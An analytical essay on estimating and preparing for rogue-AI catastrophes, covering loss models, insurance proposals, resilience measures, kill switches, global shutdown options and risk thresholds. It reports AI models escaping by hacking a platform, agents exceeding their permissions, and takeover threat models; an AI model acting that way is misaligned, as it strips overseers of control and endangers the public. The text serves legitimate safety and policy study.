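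Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, replies that a rogue AI would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. People would fight an AI that was making the planet uninhabitable, so it would either lose or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and supply chains also limit deaths until they fail, after which deaths rise steeply. Levin gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of humanity, 8 percent that it kills between 1 and 99 percent, and 29 percent that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in captivity. The 63 percent evidently includes futures without a takeover, because Levin expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of humanity on average.

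If the middle outcome kills half of humanity on average, the mean death toll across Levin's whole distribution is about 33 percent of humanity, or some 2.7 billion people. A government that stocked food and hospitals for a disaster of about that size would be preparing for an outcome that Levin thinks is very unlikely.

A death count also leaves out much of the harm. Greenblatt notes that people who survived a takeover would still lose power. If they could never regain it, any takeover would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

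### Why the mean says little

When rare events account for most of the loss, past losses are a poor guide to the mean. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 AI incidents cost $1 million each and the other one costs $100 billion. The mean is about $101 million. An analyst with records of 100 incidents has a 90 percent chance of seeing only small ones, in which case they would estimate a mean of $1 million, about 100 times too low. If the records include one large incident, the estimate is about $1 billion, ten times too high.

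Insurers face the same problem when they decide how much money to reserve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become "heavy-tailed", meaning that rare, very large losses dominate the expected loss. Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling many policies, because when one customer has a large loss, most others do not. If the tail is heavy enough, selling more policies no longer reduces the risk, because each new policy adds more exposure to a catastrophe than its premium can cover.

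### Writing disasters and pricing them

No record of losses covers disasters that have not happened yet. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. They propose a routine for moving disasters from the last group into the second:

1. An agency writes a detailed scenario, with the sequence of events and at least one point where a different action would have prevented the loss.
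2. Underwriters, the specialists who price insurance, estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost.
3. The agency adds the result to its estimate of the total risk, publishes both, and starts on another scenario.

The writers and the underwriters work separately, so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically and give it a low frequency.

A compound Poisson process then combines the estimates. Events arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, so the probability of exactly n events in t years is exp(−λt)(λt)ⁿ/n!. Each event causes a loss Z, drawn independently from a severity distribution, which gives the probability of losses of each size. If n events have happened by time t, the total loss is

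X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

The mean of X(t) is λt times the mean of Z. Independent scenarios can each have their own rate and severity, and their totals can be added together.

The following example is illustrative, with invented figures and a fixed loss for each scenario.

| Scenario | Rate per year | Loss per event | Mean loss per year | Chance of at least one in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents disable a large cloud provider | 0.1 | $20 billion | $2 billion | 63% |
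| A rogue AI shuts down power grids on several continents | 0.001 | $10 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

Over ten years, the mean loss is $120 billion, but the median is $20 billion, the cost of one cloud failure. The total exceeds the mean in only about one decade in a hundred. The standard deviation is about $1 trillion, nearly all of it from the power-grid scenario.

An analyst who considered only the cloud failure would put the ten-year mean at $20 billion, a sixth of the full figure. Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version. If an analyst who writes no scenarios still has a probability π of taking an imagined disaster into account, that analyst underestimates the yearly loss by an average of (1 − π)λξ, where ξ is the disaster's mean loss. If π is 20 percent, the shortfall for the power-grid scenario is $8 billion a year. This shortfall is relative to the underwriters' own figures,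 so if they overestimate the danger, the analyst who ignored the scenario could be closer to the truth.

Applying the method to rogue AI raises further difficulties. A scenario specific enough to include a street corner and an hour will almost certainly not happen exactly as written, so its frequency has to represent a whole class of similar events, and if those classes overlap, some losses are counted twice. Real disasters also cluster. Carpenter and colleagues point out that one newly discovered weakness can lead to a series of attacks, and that damage to power grids spreads to other sectors. The example assumes that events are independent, which gives two grid shutdowns in a decade a probability of about 1 in 20,000. That would be far too low if the first shutdown made a second easier.

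A misaligned AI might also avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose one they have not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this would make it harder for experts to share and check them.

### The terrorism model

The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, created in 2002, insurers and the government share losses from large attacks. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them and the government. All but the smallest insurers must answer. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying this exercise for AI.

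In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service is down, up to a week. Insurers estimate property damage, economic effects and disability claims. For another scenario, in which an attack on nuclear power plants releases a large amount of radiation, estimated losses came to more than $240 billion. The whole insurance program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

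AI disasters could be global, and one could set off others, so an exercise on that scale might be very different from the present one. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that insurers already estimate losses from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the damage would be similar whether or not AI was involved. They add that people considered terrorism uninsurable in autumn 2001, but a thriving industry now insures it.

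The proposal would improve estimates of severity more than estimates of risk. As the essay describes it, the exercise would estimate the cost of an attack but not its likelihood, so it would supply Z (the severity of each event) in the compound Poisson process but not λ (the rate of events). According to the essay, underwriting would also reduce the attention paid to implausible catastrophes, but the Treasury would have to ask about likelihood to achieve this. Payments by insurers and the government leave out uninsured losses, and counting deaths in dollars would require a value of a statistical life.

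### Losses without precedent

Many insurers doubt that anyone can price AI disasters. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes a wave of policy exclusions for AI losses and a lack of the frequency and severity data needed for pricing. A reader commenting on the terrorism proposal likewise argued that a risk can't be insured if it can't be quantified.

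*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) makes the objection more precise. If thousands of companies use the same AI model and it fails, they all make claims at once, so their losses are not independent. The largest possible loss has no clear limit, because the number of customers keeps growing. No customer would pay a premium high enough to cover it.

These are good reasons for a company to refuse to sell a policy, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on prevention. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. It pays for itself if the yearly probability of the disaster is above 1 in 5,000. A government that rejects the safeguard because nobody can estimate the probability is acting as though it were below 1 in 5,000, while one that bans the technology for the same reason is acting as though the expected loss exceeded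 all the benefits. Leaving a disaster out of the total, as Carpenter and colleagues' proof does, treats its expected loss as zero.

This reply is sound, but it shows only that a decision implies a number, which may still be badly wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, which is mildly encouraging for other new risks. But they had years of smaller cyber claims to learn from, and there are no systematic claims records for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) therefore takes its loss figures from scenarios and uses them to test whether policy conclusions hold under stated assumptions, without presenting them as final insurance rates. That is a reasonable standard for rogue AI too. The government doesn't need to know whether the loss would be $1 trillion or $10 trillion if a safeguard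 is worth its cost in both cases.

Financial markets could provide another estimate. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. The return investors demand would partly reflect how likely they think the disaster is. This works only for disasters that leave a functioning financial system, since investors have no reason to demand compensation for a loss that would make money worthless. Trout (2024) notes that governments, as insurers of last resort, could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

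### Whether humanity recovers

Sienicki and Sienicki treat catastrophe and existential catastrophe as separate events with separate probabilities. They call their work a failure-mode analysis, meaning that it traces how a process could go wrong and which barriers might stop it. The first probability, P(C), is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The second, Q, is the chance that humanity avoids an existential outcome if that catastrophe happens. Besides extinction and permanent disempowerment, they count a permanent loss of the capacity to sustain a civilisation as existential. The total existential risk is

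P(C) × (1 − Q) + G

where G is the probability of an existential outcome without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual and permanent disempowerment. At 0.002 catastrophes a year, the rate in the earlier invented example, a Q of 80 percent means 0.0004 existential catastrophes a year.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates for either probability, but they warn against judging a safety measure by Q alone. If the measure mainly prevents catastrophes that humanity would have recovered from, a larger share of the remaining ones will be existential, so Q falls even if total existential risk also falls. The figures below are invented, and G is 1 percent throughout.

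| | Recoverable catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | P(C) | Q | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 8% | 2% | 10% | 80% | 3% |
| Better prevention, mainly of recoverable catastrophes | 2% | 1% | 3% | 67% | 2% |
| Better recovery | 9% | 1% | 10% | 90% | 2% |

Better prevention and better recovery reduce total existential risk equally, but they move Q in opposite directions. At equal cost, prevention is the better choice here because it also avoids most recoverable catastrophes, each of which could kill millions, but an official who looked only at Q would choose recovery. Q could reach 90 percent without any improvement in safety if the chance of a recoverable catastrophe rose from 8 to 18 percent and the existential risk stayed the same.

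Q is also the harder of the two probabilities to study. Exercises and local incidents can show how quickly a hospital or power company restores its services, but they usually take place while the rest of society is working normally. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that after a civilisation-scale catastrophe, recovery plans may depend on the same infrastructure they are supposed to replace.

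## Societal resilience and the measures proposed

Developers' safeguards sometimes fail, so governments also need plans for AI systems that have got past them. Bengio and colleagues sort societal resilience measures into four groups by function. Most of their examples come from dangers that did not involve AI.

| Function | What the measure does | Against a cyberattack | Against a biological attack |
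|---|---|---|---|
| Resist | Makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens | Stronger log-in checks, regular searches for weaknesses | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Absorb | Keeps critical functions going during the shock | Isolating infected systems while backups take over | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine |
| Recover | Restores normal functions afterwards | Rebuilding systems from offline backups | Stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics |
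| Adapt | Changes systems so that the next shock does less harm | Incident reports that other organisations can learn from | Stronger international biosecurity rules |

One measure can serve several functions. These examples have no separate category for loss of control, but a rogue AI might use either kind of attack.

Alignment changes what an AI system tries to do, and developers' safeguards, such as monitoring and test environments, limit what it can do while the developers are running it. Other people, such as hospital managers, grid operators and governments, are responsible for most resilience measures, and many of these measures help whatever the AI's goals are. Resilience is also broader than robustness. A power grid is robust if it keeps working through a storm of a certain strength. It is resilient if engineers can also restart it quickly after a stronger storm and then rebuild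 it to withstand more. This ability to recover and adapt matters for rogue AI because nobody knows how severe a shock to design for.

Including "resist" in the definition of resilience blurs the line between resilience and prevention, and the glossary of the same international report leaves the word out. An analyst who counts stronger log-in checks as both prevention and resilience will count their benefit twice.

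### Prevention, response and resilience

A model published by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg in 2020 helps to show where each measure acts. In this model, a catastrophe leads to human extinction only if it starts, grows to a global scale and then kills even the last survivors. The reference entry *Defense in depth* lists these threats as origin, scaling and endgame, and matches them with three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. The probability of extinction is

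P(origin) × P(scaling, once it has started) × P(endgame, once it is global)

Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 10, 20 and 5 percent gives a risk of 0.1 percent. Halving any one of them halves the risk, so cutting the last from 5 to 2.5 percent reduces the risk as much as cutting the second from 20 to 10 percent. The best layer to strengthen is therefore the one whose probability costs the least to halve, which is often one that has received little funding so far.

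This equality holds only for extinction, because prevention also avoids smaller disasters. In the basic risk equation, prevention lowers the incident frequency f, response lowers the escalation probability v, and the last layer lowers the loss L. The three-layer model uses "resilience" only for that last layer. The four functions also cover much of the response layer, and the measures below follow that wider meaning.

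### Reducing what a rogue AI can reach

Some measures reduce exposure to a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher wants engineers to base them on physical and mathematical limits that apply to any AI system, however intelligent, and gives two examples:

- Robots and other autonomous machines would need regular cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure that people control. The hardware would enforce this, so that no software could override it.
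- Large power plants and grids would keep a rapid physical shutdown under human control, which nobody could bypass by a cyberattack alone. Restarting them would require two people to authenticate themselves in person.

*Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at the think tank RAND, argues that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Safeguards based on those limits would force the system to use methods that are more likely to fail or attract attention, though an attack would still be possible.

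A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, points out that a society able to stop a superintelligence when it tried to do harm would also be protected against a hostile government or company using an obedient one. Solving alignment would not give that protection.

Making this work would be a very large project. Gruetzemacher proposes that experts draw up and maintain an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep recovery possible, but doesn't know which organisation could manage this. Many of the measures would achieve little unless most countries adopted them. Like a fault tree, the list would cover only the routes to catastrophe that somebody had thought of.

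Measures that reduce exposure can also increase vulnerability. If delivery robots stop whenever they lose contact with the authorisation service, a long power cut could stop food deliveries when people need them most. Designers would have to decide which machines should stop by default and which need a manual mode.

AI can help with this work. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents now find previously unknown software flaws, which defenders can repair. They add that one such agent, Google's Big Sleep, reportedly helped foil a real attack in 2025. But attackers can use the same abilities, and it isn't clear which side will gain more.

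### Stopping an incident

For accidental incidents, such as trading agents that react to each other too fast, Gruetzemacher proposes a circuit breaker, an automatic mechanism that is installed in advance, disconnects the systems involved and is easy to reset. If the circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Similar mechanisms already halt trading on US stock exchanges when prices fall too fast and shut down nuclear reactors when readings leave the safe range.

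An adversarial AI adapts to the response, so resetting quickly would be dangerous. Officials would escalate in steps, each requiring more senior approval, and keep every restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, but preparing for escalation would need the kind of legal authority used for national security.

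Both kinds of response have three classes of severity:

| Class | Scale | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national networks split into segments | Network shutdowns, loss of access to computing power |
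| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher's rule for choosing a class is that the incident should be at least roughly as damaging as the response. Class 2 would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so it is suitable only if humanity is about to lose control of its future. Circuit breakers are generally unsuitable at this level because of false alarms. If an automatic Class 2 shutdown would kill 10 million people and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off by mistake each year, false alarms alone would kill an average of 10,000 people a year.

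After containing the AI, responders have to remove it before the restrictions are lifted, because lifting them too early could undo the containment. The restrictions do more harm the longer removal takes, so L depends partly on how fast responders can work.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, although officials can't choose between a circuit breaker and escalation until they know which kind of incident they face. In one of the 2026 escapes, OpenAI models that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face were on the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A response plan that assumes detection within minutes would not have helped in that case.

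OpenAI has since overhauled its response system and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", as reported in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Powerful AI systems run on many computers at once, so switching off one machine would not stop them. Companies are therefore combining tools that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the computing resources the agents use. In Congress, Lieu and others have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require such mechanisms. The bill is contested, for example in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

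### Global options of last resort

Stopping a rogue AI that had spread around the world might require global action. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assessed three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most extreme measure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody can predict how much equipment the pulse would disable, and it could wreck the power and communications networks that people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this measure may not be viable.

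The aim of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. The shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and the control systems of critical infrastructure. It would probably be incomplete, because engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail, and there are few if any central points for switching it off. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

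The third option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer considers these more promising and less destructive, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer finds that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that this makes prevention especially important. The assessment deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and options that governments had coordinated in advance, so the finding doesn't cover them. Gruetzemacher adds that even a partial network shutdown can be useful, although some copies of the AI would probably continue to spread.

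In a risk model, v should therefore rise sharply with time, because an AI confined to one data centre is a Class 0 problem with known solutions, but there may be no good solution once it has spread around the world. Faster detection could thus lower v more than a stronger last resort would.

### Living through the response

A drastic response also does less harm if people can live through it. Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicine and power, along with plans to keep the government working. Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though no country has acted on their findings. Shops and factories rely on digital systems to order and move goods, so losing those systems for even a few days could cause severe shortages. Heating is a particular concern in cold countries in winter. In the United States, the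 Department of Homeland Security is responsible for such planning, but the public can't tell whether its plans would work if infrastructure failed nationwide.

*No Place to Hide?* reviews research on how well different regions could withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, including large cyberattacks and electromagnetic pulses, though not rogue AI. No region is resilient to all of them. Australia does best across the widest range, but even it would depend on trade and international cooperation. The most common advantages are isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good government and decentralised systems. Some of these conflict, so a country preparing for one catastrophe may become less ready for another.

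Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations also make containment more likely. Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill millions of their citizens may hesitate until it is too late, but they are more likely to order it if they know people will have food and heat. Preparations for the last layer of defence would then also strengthen the response, which the three-layer model treats separately.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Let p be the probability that an AI will kill D people if nobody acts, e the chance that a shutdown prevents this, and C the number of people the shutdown itself would kill. A shutdown saves lives on average if

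p × e × D > C

If the AI would kill one billion people, the shutdown is worth ordering once p exceeds these values:

| Deaths caused by the shutdown | If it works half the time | If it works 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2% | 20% |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 2% |

Preparations that reduce a shutdown's death toll from 10 million to 1 million allow leaders to act when p is ten times lower. But a shutdown that rarely works would cancel out this gain, so Vermeer's doubts about its effectiveness matter as much as the collateral damage.

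The lower threshold has a drawback that Gruetzemacher's argument doesn't address. If leaders order a shutdown whenever p reaches 0.2 percent, 499 out of 500 shutdowns at that threshold will be unnecessary, and each will kill a million people. On average, shutdowns at that threshold will prevent as many deaths as they cause, but no government would survive many such mistakes, and after the first few it would probably stop responding to alarms. Better ways of verifying an incident would raise p in real emergencies and lower it in false alarms, so they are needed alongside stocks of food and medicine.

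Gruetzemacher also suggests that resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because the system would be less sure of succeeding. This is plausible only for a system that plans a takeover and weighs its chances. It wouldn't deter the kind of agent METR observed, which exceeds its permissions to finish a task.

### Resilience as a national advantage

Governments may be reluctant to pay for protection against a catastrophe that might never happen. RAND's Brian Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives them a different reason to invest. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in a complex system can combine in unforeseen ways, and that if the parts are tightly linked, the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common,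 with most falling far short of a catastrophe.

A country's gain from AI is then the benefit minus the cost of these accidents, added up over many years. Jackson describes four possible futures, from one where the accidents are minor to one where they cost far more than AI is worth. In the two middle cases, a country that adopts advanced AI late can overtake the leader if its accident costs are just 5 percent lower.

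The size of this effect depends on how much damage the accidents do. In the illustration below, both countries gain 100 units a year from AI, and the second starts five years after the first.

| Leader's accident costs per year | Leader's net gain per year | Follower's net gain per year | When the follower overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 105 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 16 years |
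| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | After 7 years |

If the leader's costs are 102, it loses 2 units a year while the follower gains 3.1. So resilience can decide the race when accidents consume almost all the benefits of AI, but it makes little difference when they consume half. The illustration also assumes that resilience is free. If the follower's preparations cost 4.9 units a year, its advantage in the last row disappears.

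Jackson's proposals cover everyone from individuals to national governments:

- Individuals could keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't access.
- Companies could limit how fast agents act and what they have permission to do. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five companies said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.
- Infrastructure operators could keep the ability to run their systems by hand, and data centres could learn to shut off one customer's AI without cutting off all the others.
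- Local authorities could check whether they have the legal power to disconnect a facility whose AI is disrupting essential services.

Many of these steps would help in an ordinary cyberattack or storm, and most work even if no one knows whether a person or an AI caused the problem. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly advises the United States to prioritize measures that avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes.

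The argument that resilience is an advantage is strongest for frequent, moderate accidents, because Jackson sets aside the most extreme scenarios. Competition might lead a company to limit its agents' permissions, but it gives nobody much reason to store food for a month-long national shutdown, so governments would probably have to pay for that.

### How well anyone has tested the measures

Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but there is little concrete evidence of how well most measures would work against dangers from AI. Spending on resilience is also low compared with investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants to protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has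 pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it will support.

One reason for the shortfall is that whoever pays for resilience receives only part of the benefit. Jackson notes that a company may not bother to protect itself if it expects to suffer from the failures of less careful companies anyway. Governments can change this with tax credits and public contracts, or by making companies liable for the harm they cause.

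*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played senior US national security officials who had to work out what was happening and recommend a response to the president. Gruetzemacher's argument depends on whether leaders would order drastic action. The exercise tests this, but four runs are too few to estimate a probability. Even if all four groups had chosen a shutdown, the chance that another group would refuse could be as high as 53 percent, at 95 percent confidence. People in an exercise also know that nobody will die as a result of their decision.

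Real outages provide harder numbers, and they show that recovery can be slow even when the cause is stopped quickly. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but some customers took days to recover because technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

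The blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. An alarm system had failed without the operators noticing, which allowed a local fault to spread. Services also depend on each other during recovery. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

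Analysts could use such records to estimate the harm from a Class 1 response that lasts a few days. The records are a poor guide to anything longer or larger, because in all three cases outside help was available and nothing was working against the repair crews. Harm may also rise faster than the length of an outage, since a hospital with fuel for three days can manage a two-day blackout but not a two-week one. Governments can safely rehearse Class 0 measures and parts of Class 1, by disconnecting one data centre or running one region's water supply by hand. They can't rehearse a Class 2 shutdown without causing the harm they want to measure, so any estimate of how many people would survive one has to come from models.

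## Fixed limits on acceptable risk

Safeguards and resilience can reduce the risk of a catastrophe but not eliminate it, so somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. One way is to set a risk threshold in advance, which is a limit on the probability of a specified harm over a specified period. A company that exceeds the threshold has to add safeguards or stop. Aviation and nuclear power have used such limits for decades. They are harder to apply to rogue AI, because the harm could be millions of times greater and nobody can yet estimate its probability well enough to show that a developer is within the limit.

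### Limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the limits that several industries use. In the UK nuclear industry, the annual risk of death that one plant poses to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

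When a risk falls between the two nuclear figures, operators have to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets out the legal test. An operator can refuse a further safety measure only by showing that its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would remove. There is no formula for gross disproportion, but for high risks the regulator starts from a factor of 10.

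Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 100 people, and a new valve would halve that chance for the plant's remaining 40 years. The valve would save 0.02 lives on average. If the operator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £40,000. With a factor of 10, the operator would then have to install the valve unless it cost more than £400,000.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, described three regions of risk in a 1992 document on nuclear power. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces its rules for other major hazards to that document. But HSE's limits vary by industry, partly because people may accept some hazards more readily than others.

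A limit per hour, per task or per model doesn't cap the total risk while the use of AI keeps growing. At the aviation limit of 1 in a billion per hour, an airline that flies a million hours a year can expect one catastrophic failure in 1,000 years. A million AI agents running around the clock would accumulate about 8.8 billion hours a year, so the same limit would allow almost nine catastrophic failures every year.

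The UK nuclear figures concern individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies. ONR normally considers a hypothetical member of the public with the highest exposure, such as someone living at the edge of the site. Societal risk concerns single events that kill many people, and ONR has separate targets for accidents that could kill 100 or more.

Regulators often draw societal limits as an F–N curve, which shows the highest acceptable frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. A simple version is F = C/Nᵃ, where C sets the overall strictness and a sets how fast the limit tightens as deaths increase. Suppose the limit for 10 or more deaths is one accident in 1,000 years. If a is 1, the limit for 100 or more deaths is one in 10,000 years, so frequency times deaths stays the same. If a is 2, the limit is one in 100,000 years, so a large accident counts as worse than several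 small ones that kill as many people in total.

Societal limits vary far more than individual ones. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Industries do not always meet these limits. When HSE estimated the risk around some 1,400 major hazard sites in Britain, about 50 exceeded a criterion of one accident in 5,000 years that could harm 50 or more people.

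ONR, the nuclear regulator, does not use its numerical framework for security. Security threats come from an "intelligent adversary", whose planned actions ONR considers unsuited to numerical estimates, so its inspectors judge threats and targets qualitatively. An AI system that deliberately works around its safeguards is more like a saboteur than faulty equipment. Nuclear limits may therefore suit accidental loss of control, but ONR would probably not apply them to an AI system that acts as an adversary.

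### Compton's three in a million

Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere in an unstoppable chain reaction. According to a magazine interview published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

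In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) doubts that any calculation produced such a figure. The Los Alamos scientists argued from established physics that there was no reason to expect a runaway reaction. Their analysis contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Kent asked Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the original work, about this in 2000. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

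Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that three in a million was roughly the highest risk Compton would accept in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. The interview caused no public controversy.

### Kent's limit for global catastrophes

Kent wanted physicists to compare such risks with limits that society had already agreed. His example was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a reaction that consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists pointed out that similar collisions happen naturally in space, and calculated upper bounds on the danger from the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars. One group's main bound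 was 1 in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, which it described as safe. Kent disagreed, and his argument leads to a general limit:

1. A bound is reassuring by itself only if people would still go ahead knowing that the true risk was that high.
2. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of 120 lives.
3. Societies are averse to risk, and the loss of N lives is at least N times as bad as the loss of one. The gamble is therefore at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people, which no government would allow for a physics experiment.
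4. UK policy on radioactive waste required operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it fell below 1 in a million per year. Typical accidents of this kind would kill fewer than ten people, so the policy in effect rejected a risk above 1 in a million per year of killing about five.
5. The whole population is about a billion times larger than five people, so the limit for killing everyone should be about a billion times lower.

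The last step is

10⁻⁶ per year × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

or one in a million billion per year. This counts only people alive now. Kent also considers a world in which 10 billion people at a time live for 100 years each, for the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. That adds up to 10¹⁷ lives, 10 million times as many as are alive at once, and lowers the limit to 10⁻²² per year. He acknowledges that this extension is controversial.

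The collider debate also shows that experts can easily misread small probabilities. The group that calculated the 1 in 50 million bound said it meant the collider could run safely for 500 million years. If the true risk equalled the bound, the cumulative hazard over that time would be 1, which corresponds to a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

### Objections to Kent's limit

Kent's starting point is debatable. The waste policy capped the risk at 1 in 100,000 per year, and 1 in a million was the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements. Other industries have very different limits. The table below applies Kent's scaling to several of these limits, using today's world population of about 8 billion.

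| Existing limit | Expected deaths per year at the limit | Equivalent yearly limit for killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| UK transport of dangerous substances, 1,000 deaths: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Same: acceptable below 1 in a million per year | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| UK radioactive waste, about 5 deaths: cap of 1 in 100,000 per year | 0.00005 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Same: reduce until below 1 in a million per year | 0.000005 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
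| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels, 1,000 deaths: unacceptable above 1 in a billion per year | 0.000001 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Same: acceptable below 1 in 100 billion per year | 0.00000001 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The results differ by a factor of 10 million, so 10⁻¹⁵ is one of many limits that existing policy could support. But even the loosest limit is 300,000 times stricter than Compton's three in a million, and it applies to every year instead of a single test.

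Other critics reject the scaling itself. The leader of the safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A serious version of this view is based only on fairness to each individual. If the chance of human extinction is 1 in a million per year, each person faces a yearly risk that the UK nuclear industry considers broadly acceptable, so the limit could be set there. Kent's figure is a billion times lower only because he adds up the risk over everybody. However, regulators set separate and usually stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Kent's assumption that a large disaster is at least proportionally worse than a small one is close to what they already do.

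The argument also appears to ignore benefits, which are the only reason to take a risk. Kent accepts that a discovery at the collider might one day save many lives, and that even a small chance of this could outweigh a tiny chance of catastrophe. But he replies that the third step already takes benefits into account, because governments would refuse to let the collider kill 120 people whatever it might discover. This reply is weaker for AI, because governments allow cars and medicines that kill far more than 120 people, and supporters of AI expect its benefits to be at least as large as theirs.

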